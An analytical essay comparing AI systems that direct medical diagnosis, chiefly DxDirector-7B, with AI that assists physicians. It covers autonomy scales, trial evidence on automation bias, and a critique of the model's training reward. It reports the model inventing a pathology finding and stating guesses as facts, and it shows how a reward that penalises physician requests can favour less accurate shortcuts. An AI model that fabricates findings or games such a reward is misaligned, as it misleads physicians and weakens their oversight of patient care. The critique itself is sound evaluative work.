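# AI that leads diagnosis and AI that assists it: workflow, workload and physician oversight

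## Making a diagnosis, and the two places an AI can take in it

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease or condition explains a patient's symptoms. Physicians can now get help with it from large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and can hold a conversation and reason in writing. An LLM can either assist with a diagnosis or direct it. As an assistant, it answers the physician's questions, and the physician decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order. As a director, it chooses each next question and test and draws the conclusion, while physicians carry out or approve parts of the process.

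AI's familiar role in diagnosis is to assist the physician. The plainest proposal for AI to lead instead is *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, August 2025), which calls for AI to be the "primary director" of diagnosis, with physicians as its assistants. It presents DxDirector-7B, a model that runs a diagnosis from the first complaint onward and relies on physicians for what software cannot do.

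### How a diagnosis proceeds

An invented patient, a man of 64, tells his physician that he is always tired and gets out of breath on the stairs. This is his chief complaint, the patient's own first description of what is wrong. Neither of them knows that he has bowel cancer. The tumour bleeds too little for him to see, but over months the bleeding has used up his iron and left him anaemic, so his blood carries too little oxygen.

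The physician starts with the history, asking the patient how long he has had his symptoms, whether his chest hurts, whether he smokes, how he sleeps and what medicines he takes. From his answers she forms a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings so far. The list could include heart failure, lung disease, anaemia, an underactive thyroid and depression. Then she examines him. His lungs sound clear, his ankles look normal, and the insides of his eyelids are pale, so anaemia moves up the list. A blood count confirms anaemia, since his haemoglobin is 92 grams per litre and a man should have about 130 or more. A further test shows that his iron stores are nearly empty.

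At this point the case can go wrong even if every fact is right. Iron-deficiency anaemia is a correct diagnosis, it explains the patient's trouble with the stairs, and its treatment is cheap. If the physician stops here, she prescribes iron tablets and he feels better for a while, but the tumour grows. If she goes on to ask why a man of 64 is short of iron, she orders a colonoscopy, because slow bleeding from the gut is a common cause. A specialist examines the large bowel through a camera on a flexible tube, finds a growth and takes a sample, in which a pathologist identifies cancer.

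The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, settle on a working diagnosis and repeat. They take a history, examine the patient, order tests and refer to colleagues in whatever order suits the case, continually judging whether they know enough. Once they have narrowed the list to one or two candidates, they check whether the leading diagnosis explains all the signs, whether it fits the patient, and whether one diagnosis is sufficient. They need only reduce uncertainty enough to choose the next step well. Treatment also provides information, such as whether the man's blood count falls again after a course of iron.

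Xu and colleagues divide the work in the loop into directing, which means deciding what clinical problem to solve next, and executing, which means solving it. They draw directing as an inner circle and executing as an outer one. Asking why the patient has run out of iron is directing. Performing the colonoscopy that answers the question is executing, and so is recalling that bowel tumours bleed. Executing can be mental or manual, and it can take great skill. An LLM that interprets a blood count at a physician's request is executing, and so is a specialist who performs a colonoscopy because an AI requested one.

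### The same patient with an assistant and with a director

When the AI assists, the physician chooses the first question and takes the history herself. She may then describe the case to an LLM and ask for a list of possible causes. She decides which of these deserve attention and examines the patient without the LLM. She chooses the blood tests, a nurse draws the blood, and the laboratory runs the tests. She may give the results to the LLM, which interprets them as iron deficiency.

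The next step depends on the physician. If she asks for the right dose of iron, the model gives her a dose. A good model may add that a man of the patient's age needs to be checked for bleeding, but she can skip that line. If she asks why the iron is low, the model lists the causes, and she orders the colonoscopy. If she doesn't consult the model at this point, it contributes nothing. She can stop using the AI at any step and continue the diagnosis without it. She signs the diagnosis and every order.

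With the AI as director, the model starts with only the chief complaint. It chooses the first question, perhaps whether the patient's chest hurts when he climbs. The patient or a physician enters the answer, depending on the system. The model builds the differential and reorders it. Soon it reaches a clinical operation, a step software cannot perform, such as a physical examination, a blood test or a scan. It requests an examination of the lungs, ankles and eyelids, and the physician performs it and reports her findings. The model then chooses the blood count and the iron test. Staff draw the blood, the physician enters the results, and the model interprets them.

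Now the model, rather than the physician, decides whether to look for the cause of the man's iron deficiency. If it does, it requests a colonoscopy, a specialist performs one, and the model reports the cancer. If it does not, it gives iron-deficiency anaemia as the final diagnosis. The physician, who has done everything the software requested, then receives a diagnosis that is accurate but omits the cancer.

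The DxDirector proposal changed between preprint and publication on who can stop the process and who signs. In the preprint, physicians fulfil the model's requests and return the results. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), as published in *Nature Communications*, calls the model a "collaborative tool" and describes a second model that monitors for danger to the patient. Physicians can take over at any time, and they keep the final decision. On those terms, the physician in the anaemia case can halt the process at every step and signs at the end. But the published paper still says that the AI "leads the entire diagnostic process with minimal physician involvement", which is in tension with that oversight. The right to stop the process is useful to a physician who has grounds for stopping it, and one who came in to examine the patient's eyelids may have few.

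### The range between them

Other proposals fall between these two arrangements. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, would let an AI act alone on some patients and support clinicians with the rest, according to criteria that people define beforehand. Depending on the criteria, the anaemic man could count as a simple case, because his blood results are unambiguous, or as a case for a physician, because one explanation for them is cancer. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes an "AI Resident", modelled on a junior hospital doctor, that prepares packages of low-risk, routine work for a clinician to review. It would deliberately slow people down where the risk is high. For this patient, it might collect the results and assemble the paperwork for a clinician to check.

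Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a way to place such systems on one scale. It has five levels, here with what each could mean once the man's iron result is in:

| Level | Name | The anaemia patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The AI retrieves the normal range for iron stores or a guideline on anaemia. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The AI recommends a colonoscopy. The physician writes the order, or doesn't. |
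| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The AI prepares the order, ready to send. It goes out when the physician authorises it for this man. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The AI sends the order itself, within limits the hospital set in advance. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The AI runs the investigation over weeks and changes the plan as results arrive. |

Two of the steps between levels matter most. Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2 the AI produces the order itself, rather than advice that a person has to turn into an order, and a person has to release it with an authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. Beyond it the AI acts without anyone authorising the action for that patient at that time, under a decision people made earlier about a class of patients.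 *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, makes the same distinction between drafting a set of orders for approval and placing one, and adds that human oversight matters most before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and less as a nominal review at the end.

The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. One system could be at A3 for booking a repeat blood test and at A1 for suggesting a colonoscopy. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional rather than treating A4 as a goal, and they think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks.

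The scale sets a level by who has the authority to execute an action and whether a person authorises it case by case. The AI's influence on the decision is described but does not affect the level, so the scale differs slightly from the contrast between assistant and director. An AI could choose every question in the anaemia case and still rank no higher than A1 or A2, as long as each request went through a physician. DxDirector-7B, on the 2026 description, looks like a system of this kind. Whether it belongs at those levels depends on whether the physician's authorisation is "informed". A physician who orders the colonoscopy because the software requested it, with no view of her own about why, has authorised it in form only.

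Other authors divide the range differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts a step lower, with tools that do no reasoning. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* grades tasks instead of machines, and its tier 0 holds work that physicians should not delegate, including high-stakes diagnostic judgement whose results are hard to verify. Deciding whether to look for a cancer would plausibly belong there, which amounts to an objection to AI directors in general. None of these schemes has been tested much. Liu and Liu themselves call for independent evaluation of whether different people would assign the same system the same level.

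### Why reverse the roles, and why not

Xu and colleagues give three reasons for having AI lead diagnosis. First, patient demand is growing faster than physicians' capacity to diagnose, a claim they support with references but no figure of their own. Second, physicians often misdiagnose, at a rate "close to 20%". Third, LLMs currently help with only parts of the work. They do well when given a complete record, but a real case starts with a vague complaint, and a physician still has to do most of the reasoning and design the tests that turn the complaint into a record.

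Xu and colleagues' figure of "close to 20%" for diagnostic error is too high as a general rate. They cite two works for it, and the one that surveys the measurements, from 2013, gives 10–15%. That range began as the judgement of Arthur Elstein, a psychologist who spent his career studying how doctors think, and experiments have since come close to it. When researchers sent people with textbook cases of common diseases into clinics unannounced, physicians got 13–15% wrong. Autopsies find major discrepancies in 10–20% of cases, but they cover only patients who died and whom someone chose to examine. *Bringing diagnosis into the quality and safety equations* (Graber, Wachter and Cassel, 2012) also puts the incidence at 10–20%, so "close to 20%" is the top of that range.

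Recent estimates are mostly lower and vary widely by setting. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a 2026 paper, summarises earlier studies as finding errors in 5–13% of outpatients and 5–23% of inpatients. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, general practitioners reviewed the notes from 2,057 randomly chosen consultations in England and agreed on a possible, likely or certain missed opportunity in 4.3% of them. They judged that 37% of those misses caused moderate to severe avoidable harm. The 4.3% figure is probably low, because reviewers can find only what the notes contain and many consultations involve no new diagnosis to miss. Nobody knows the true incidence, but one in ten would be a safer round number than one in five.

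One in ten is still a great many patients, and the English review contains stronger evidence for AI-led diagnosis than the 20% figure. In 68% of the missed opportunities, the problem lay partly in the encounter itself, in the history, the examination or the choice of tests. Follow-up and the tracking of results played a part in 48%, and most cases had more than one cause. Much of what happens in the encounter is deciding what to ask and test, and an assistant that waits for questions cannot make up for one the physician never thought to ask. But this finding alone does not show that the AI should lead. A system at A1 that read every blood result and flagged, without being prompted, a 64-year-old man's unexplained iron deficiency would fill the same gap and leave the physician in charge. Full reversal is justified only if the AI also chooses its questions better than physicians do and the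 work it saves outweighs what physicians lose by handing over that choice.

Physicians may be less able to notice mistakes when an AI leads the diagnosis. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a 2026 interview study, physicians and nurses distinguished, without being prompted, between AI that supports decisions and AI that organises the whole workflow, and they saw a need to monitor the second kind. One nurse welcomed the relief from organisational work but added, "I would still want to know" what the system had done. A physician who takes the history and chooses the tests builds up her own picture of the patient and can check an AI's answer against it. If the AI does this work, she may never form that picture. Xu and colleagues aim to minimise both physicians' workload and the medical expertise the process requires of them. In the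 anaemia case, a physician would need that expertise to look for the cause of the iron loss after a correct diagnosis of iron deficiency.

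## When the physician leads and the AI assists

A physician who leads a diagnosis can ignore the AI, and most do. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) in which only 17% of the physicians who use AI used it to help with diagnoses, while 39% used it to summarise research or standards of care. Researchers often find that physicians using an AI do worse at diagnosis than the same AI alone. Some people now take this as a reason to let the AI lead.

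### What the physician sees, and when

The simplest form of assistance is a chat window, where the physician types a question or pastes in the case and the model answers. Physicians tend to type little. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), clinicians using AMIE, a Google LLM tuned for diagnosis, asked it about three questions per case. The questions averaged nine words and the answers averaged 238.

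In radiology, the physician usually doesn't have to ask the AI for help. When she opens an X-ray, the software's estimate of how likely each condition is appears beside it. AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Kenya, also works without being asked. According to epocrates, it checks each note as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red flag. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a red flag that led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, tests an AI that makes suggestions while the physician is still taking the history.

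These designs also differ in whether the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. A radiologist who sees the AI's estimate along with the image has no independent view to compare it with, while a clinician at Penda has already written down a diagnosis by the time the flag turns red.

### Physicians who scored below their own assistant

The best-known trial is now dated, since it ran in late 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference works. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the GPT-4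 group a median of 76% and the other group 74%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed far better than they did. Goh and colleagues suspect that the physicians' prompts were the reason, since the physicians had no training in prompting, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds before running the model alone. A later trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on five cases about how to manage a patient and found more benefit. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they still did not beat GPT-4 alone.

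The assistant clearly helped clinicians in the AMIE study. McDuff and colleagues had 20 clinicians write differential diagnoses for 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with two clinicians reading each case. Both first answered without help. One then revised their own list using search engines and reference works, and the other could also use AMIE. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis came first on the list and how often it appeared in the top ten.

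| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

With AMIE, clinicians added the correct diagnosis to their list in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With a search engine, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. AMIE was much better than search at helping clinicians include the right disease, but hardly better at helping them rank it first. Revising the list took about seven minutes either way. AMIE's own lists were still better than the ones clinicians made with its help, even though clinicians could see the images and tables in the case reports and AMIE had only the text.

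### Too much weight and too little

A physician can misuse an AI's answer in two opposite ways. Suppose the physician of the man with iron-deficiency anaemia plans a colonoscopy, but the AI wrongly attributes his low iron to diet. If she cancels the colonoscopy because of that answer, she shows automation bias. Now suppose she plans to prescribe only iron tablets, and the AI recommends a colonoscopy. If she gives this advice less weight than the AI's accuracy deserves and still prescribes only the tablets, she shows automation neglect. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) keeps separate scores for physicians whom the AI misleads and those whom it fails to correct. An average over all cases hides the difference, because the same physician can make both errors.

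The most careful measurement comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The AI was an image classifier, which is narrower than an LLM, and its only input was the X-ray. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They compared every reading with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts.

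Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a reader ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk in which one of the researchers reported that the AI's stated probabilities also had smaller errors than those of 90% of the radiologists. Yet showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by 4%. The clinical history did help, so they were getting something useful from information the AI never had. A radiologist who combined her own judgement with the AI's perfectly would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

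The radiologists had not ignored the AI, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to its own. To find out what they did with it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the readings:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A reader who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. She shows automation bias if *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect if it is smaller. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. If a radiologist thinks a condition is as likely as not, and the AI result is strong enough to multiply the odds by ten, she should end up about 91% sure. With a *b* of 0.26, she ends up about 65% sure. Distrust doesn't seem to explain this, because only 16% of participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

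Automation neglect reduces the benefit of good advice, but it can't explain why advice sometimes did harm. A radiologist who adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but by too little, will change her decision only when she should. Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists perform worse when the prediction was uncertain, which offset the gains when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent. They attribute the harm to double counting. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so a faint shadow that raises one's estimate will often raise the other's, but radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their estimates where a correct calculation would have lowered them.

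The average radiologist in this experiment gave the AI too little weight and still did worse on some cases with its help. Individual results varied widely, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. The classifier dates from 2019 and the task was narrow, so I would not apply the 0.26 figure to a physician who chats with an LLM and gets reasons as well as a number.

In other experiments, researchers deliberately gave physicians wrong advice, and the results clearly show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025 and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Roughly 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the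 advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with clean advice, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show that bad advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals made that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice helped them greatly, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

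Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. On the wrong ones, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. A good product would fail less often, and these experiments don't show how physicians behave when errors are rare.

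### Who answers first

If seeing the AI's answer early pulls physicians towards it, an effect known as automation bias, one remedy is to have them decide first. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with radiologists. Some saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and others saw them only after making a provisional decision. Those who saw everything at once agreed with the AI more, including when it was wrong, and their accuracy improved only slightly. Those who decided first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed, which is close to automation neglect.

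Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with GPT-4. They instructed it to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy American physicians worked through the same six cases that Goh and colleagues had used. In one group, the AI answered first. In the other, physicians wrote their own answers, pasted them into GPT-4 with the case, and could then revise them.

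Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The AI alone averaged 87%. The trial could not show whether the order affected the overall score, because it was powered to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher. Among physicians who answered first, the AI's second opinion raised that part of the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

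The physician can also pull the AI towards her own view. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when it had already seen the physician's answer, even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. A physician who shares her diagnoses when asking for a second opinion may therefore get back a version of her own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can help as well as harm. Agreement between the two is still weak evidence that either is right, unless the AI reached its view separately. A designer could have the AI record its answer before it sees the physician's, and show it to her only after she has written her own. That would keep the two opinions independent, though she would still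 have to be willing to change her mind.

Two trials with real patients had less dramatic results than the studies using written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that gathers information before the patient sees a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists who had the chatbot from those of colleagues who did not. This suggests that the specialists were not copying from it, which is reassuring about automation bias, but the notes would also look alike if the specialists paid little attention to the chatbot's assessments.

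The Kenyan trial of AI Consult tested the opposite order, in which the clinician writes first and the AI comments. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that an earlier study at Penda, covering nearly 40,000 visits, had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* then followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care, and randomly assigned the officers to work with or without the tool. Reviewers who did not know which officers had the AI judged its users' diagnoses more appropriate and their treatment plans sounder. But ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary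 care clinic get better within two weeks anyway, and only about 200 patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### From poor teamwork to AI in charge

In August 2026 *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla. They argue that once an AI consistently outperforms physicians at a task, it will also outperform physicians who use it, and that keeping a human to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some cognitive medical work by 2030. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser. Advisory Board (2026) identifies Vinod Khosla as a venture capitalist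 and Neal Khosla as the chief executive of Curai Health, so both have a business interest in the field.

Some of their evidence instead compares an AI with physicians who didn't use it. In one study they cite, according to Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, against 15.9% for 20 physicians who read 302 of them. The physicians' figures match those of the clinicians in the AMIE study before they had looked anything up. Those clinicians reached about 25% with either search or AMIE. That is still far below o3's score, but none of them had access to o3, so the comparison can't show whether working with a physician would have lowered its accuracy.

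The trials that compared AI alone with physicians using it mostly support the essay's premise. GPT-4 and AMIE both outperformed the physicians who were using them. If physicians can't use good advice in any form, removing them from the decision would raise accuracy. If the problem is that a bare chat window is a poor way to give advice, a better interface would also help, and the results of Everett and colleagues suggest that it does. Physicians without AI scored almost the same in their trial as in Goh's, as did GPT-4 alone. But physicians improved by seven to ten points with the structured partner, compared with two points with the chat window in Goh's trial. Fewer of the physicians in Everett's trial were new to such tools, which may explain part of the gain. The remaining gap between physicians using the structured partner and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance.

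The case for training is weaker. The physicians in Pakistan remained vulnerable to planted errors after twenty hours of it. Explanations don't reliably help either, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their study of radiologists that most cases should go to the AI alone or the physician alone, and few to a physician with AI advice. This would avoid poor teamwork by having physicians and AI work together on fewer cases, without putting the AI in charge of every case.

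Many people in medicine would reject the comparison with AI alone, because patients will meet the physician and the AI together. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 perspective, argues that developers should give up on the autonomous AI doctor and build teammates. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, add that academic incentives distort the evidence, since a paper in which AI outperforms physicians is quicker to produce and gets more attention than a study of the two working together. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, hold that software trained on population data can't supply the certainty an individual diagnosis needs, and that clinical judgement has to fill the gap.

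Emanuel and colleagues have a good reply to this. If the pair scores below the AI, testing only the pair hides how much the physician's involvement lowers the score, and a patient might reasonably want to know that. Toma and Yusupov's point doesn't justify preferring the pair either, because a physician's judgement about an individual is also uncertain, and it can be measured. A fair trial would therefore test the physician alone, the AI alone and the two together. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, would also want it to measure patient outcomes, because in the Kenyan trial better decisions on paper did not lead to fewer treatment failures. His objection applies to AI assistants as much as to autonomous AI.

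If the essay is right about poor teamwork between physicians and AI, that is an argument for taking the physician out of the decision or for improving the teamwork. It doesn't particularly support keeping both and reversing their roles. Physicians still make the final decision in the published version of DxDirector, so they can still give the AI too much or too little weight.

In the trials of written cases, "AI alone" meant that GPT-4 and AMIE worked from case records that clinicians had already put together. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight. McDuff and colleagues note that their study did not test how an AI gathers information under uncertainty.

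## How an AI director chooses the next step

DxDirector-7B starts with only the patient's chief complaint and a task, such as naming the disease. It gathers all other information step by step. At each step, the model first writes out its reasoning about the findings so far and what information is still missing for the diagnosis, which Xu and colleagues call "deep thinking". It then writes a question and labels it for either the LLM or a physician. The model answers questions of medical knowledge or inference itself. A physician handles questions that need an examination, a test or a conversation with the patient, and enters the result. The model then starts another step or concludes.

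In one of the transcripts in the preprint by Xu and colleagues, the model works on the case of a 24-year-old man who recently moved from Mexico and has had headaches for three weeks, with nausea, vomiting and some memory trouble. The model first requests his main symptoms and their duration from a physician. It then prompts itself to list infections common in Mexico that affect the nervous system, and produces neurocysticercosis (an infection of the brain with tapeworm larvae), malaria and encephalitis. Next it requests his CT findings from a physician. The scan shows that something has blocked the flow of fluid in his brain. After three more steps without a physician, the model correctly diagnoses neurocysticercosis.

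GPT-4o played the physician here and answered the AI director's questions from the case record. It could report CT findings because the record already contained a scan. With a new patient, a physician would have to treat a question about CT findings as a request for a scan and decide whether to order one.

The final summary gives step numbers for its statements, which lead to references. For a physician's step, the reference names what the physician did. For the model's own steps, a separate search model looks through about 24 million passages from journals and textbooks and attaches the one that best matches the question. In a test by Xu and colleagues, the search model ranked an accurate document first for 71% of queries.

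The headache case contains a bad reference and, more seriously, an invented finding. At the fifth step, the model wrote that pathology had confirmed the parasite, although neither of the physician's answers mentioned pathology. The attached reference is a passage about neurofibroma, a nerve tumour. The summary then cites the parasite's "confirmed presence" as support for the diagnosis. A better search model would not have fixed the invented finding, because textbooks don't contain this patient's results.

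### Three stages of training

Xu and colleagues built the model from Llama-2-7B, a small general-purpose LLM from 2023. They first trained it on 35,000 articles from clinical guidelines, about 16 million abstracts and 5 million full papers, using the usual LLM method of predicting the next piece of text. They mixed in some general text so that it would keep its other knowledge. This stage taught the model medicine, but not how to conduct a diagnosis.

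For the second stage, the researchers needed examples of whole diagnoses with the reasoning behind every question, which physicians rarely write down. They used other LLMs to produce 10,178 worked cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. GPT-4o extracted the clinical facts from each exam question, rewrote the case as a vague complaint in a patient's words and removed the multiple-choice options. It then wrote a series of questions and answers that led from the complaint to the solution, and labelled each question as one for the LLM or for a physician. OpenAI's o1-preview added the reasoning before each question. Medical experts reviewed samples, and the researchers revised their prompts in response.

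GPT-4o was given all the clinical facts when it wrote these cases because, Xu and colleagues explain, it could not carry out the full process well without them. The cases therefore show how a diagnosis looks to someone who already knows the test results and has little reason to order a test that turns out normal, or to follow a wrong lead and turn back. In the case of the man with anaemia, GPT-4o could go straight from tiredness to a blood count and a colonoscopy. A physician who doesn't know about the tumour also has to listen to his lungs and consider his heart, and an AI director needs to learn these steps too.

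The reasoning can also reveal results too early. Xu and colleagues found that when an LLM wrote the reasoning together with the questions and answers, the reasoning included findings that nobody had reported yet, so they had o1-preview write it separately. The trained model can still cite findings before it has evidence for them. In a transcript about a woman with a lump on her lip, its reasoning cites a positive protein stain before it has asked for the tissue findings. The physician's answer then confirms the stain, but the model had no access to the record, so it had stated a guess as a fact.

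The invented pathology finding in the headache case may have a related cause. During the second stage, the researchers trained the model's reasoning and its answers in alternating batches. When they trained the answers, they also gave the model the patient's clinical information. Because the model learned to write answers with this information, it may still report findings when it has none.

The third stage aimed to teach the model which question to ask when several are possible. Xu and colleagues took 2,000 cases and had the model generate three alternatives for each step, each with its own reasoning and question. They continued the diagnosis from each alternative to a final answer and scored the result. They then added the highest-scoring alternative to the case and repeated the procedure at the next step. This produced 23,608 training samples, about 12 per case.

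### Ten points, divided by the number of requests

The score, or reward, depends on whether the final answer is correct and how often the model asked a physician for help:

reward = 10 ÷ (number of physician requests), if the final answer is correct

reward = 0, if the final answer is wrong

A correct diagnosis scores 10 points if it takes one request, 5 if it takes two and 3.3 if it takes three. A wrong diagnosis scores zero, so any correct path scores higher than any wrong one. This scoring fits the stated principle of "ensuring correctness while minimizing the workload of human physicians".

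The formula is undefined if the model makes no requests, because it would then divide by zero. This gap matters because a model that names the right disease from the complaint alone saves the most work but examines nothing. The model would learn to prefer guessing if the training code gave such a guess a very high reward, while a guess that the code discarded would have no effect. Xu and colleagues do not say in the main text how they handled this case.

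Every request lowers the reward equally, whether it asks how long a headache has lasted or asks for a muscle biopsy, and whether it is broad or narrow. In a transcript about a woman with weak legs, the model asks about her symptoms and gets back measurements of her strength, the level of an enzyme in her blood and her IQ, all of which the formula counts as one request. The formula also ignores how serious the disease is, so missing a bowel cancer scores zero, the same as missing a cold.

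The model does not learn from the scores directly. Xu and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs in which one option is better than the other. They paired alternatives for the same step whenever their rewards differed. Training then made the reasoning in the better alternative more probable and the reasoning in the worse one less probable. It adjusted the reasoning rather than the question because the question follows from it. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

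loss = −log σ(β × (*w* − *l*))

Here *w* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the better reasoning has become since the start of this stage, and *l* is the same for the worse reasoning. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The reward only determines which reasoning counts as better, so scores of 10 and 5 have the same effect as scores of 10 and 0.

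The exact formula hardly matters, because training uses only which of two diagnoses has the higher reward. If the researchers had subtracted a hundredth of a point per request instead of dividing, they would have got the same pairs and the same training. Between two correct diagnoses, the one with fewer requests always ranks higher. The designers therefore can't change how heavily a request counts by adjusting the numbers, though they could with a method that used the size of the reward.

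### How a lucky shortcut wins

A correct answer beats a wrong one in every comparison, but the training can still favour a less accurate strategy. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from Xu and colleagues. Suppose strategy A makes two requests and reaches the right diagnosis 70% of the time, while strategy B makes three requests and is always right. Each strategy's reward is based on one independent continuation. B always earns 3.3 points, while A earns 5 points when it is right and nothing when it is wrong. A therefore wins 70% of the comparisons despite being less accurate.

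The table shows what happens if A is more or less accurate.

| How often A is right | A's average reward | B's average reward | Comparisons A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 40% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 60% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3.3 | 90% |

A wins most comparisons with a strategy that is always right if A is right more than half the time, but it has the higher average reward only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. Scoring each strategy by its average reward over many continuations would therefore stop a shortcut that is right 60% of the time from winning, but not one that is right 70% of the time.

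DPO can turn a modest majority into a strong preference. If A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, training until the loss can fall no further would multiply the model's odds of choosing A over B by (0.7 ÷ 0.3) to the power of 1/β. According to Xu and colleagues, β is usually between 0.1 and 0.5. The odds rise about fivefold at 0.5 and nearly 5,000-fold at 0.1. Real training would probably stop well short of this, but it would push the model in the same direction.

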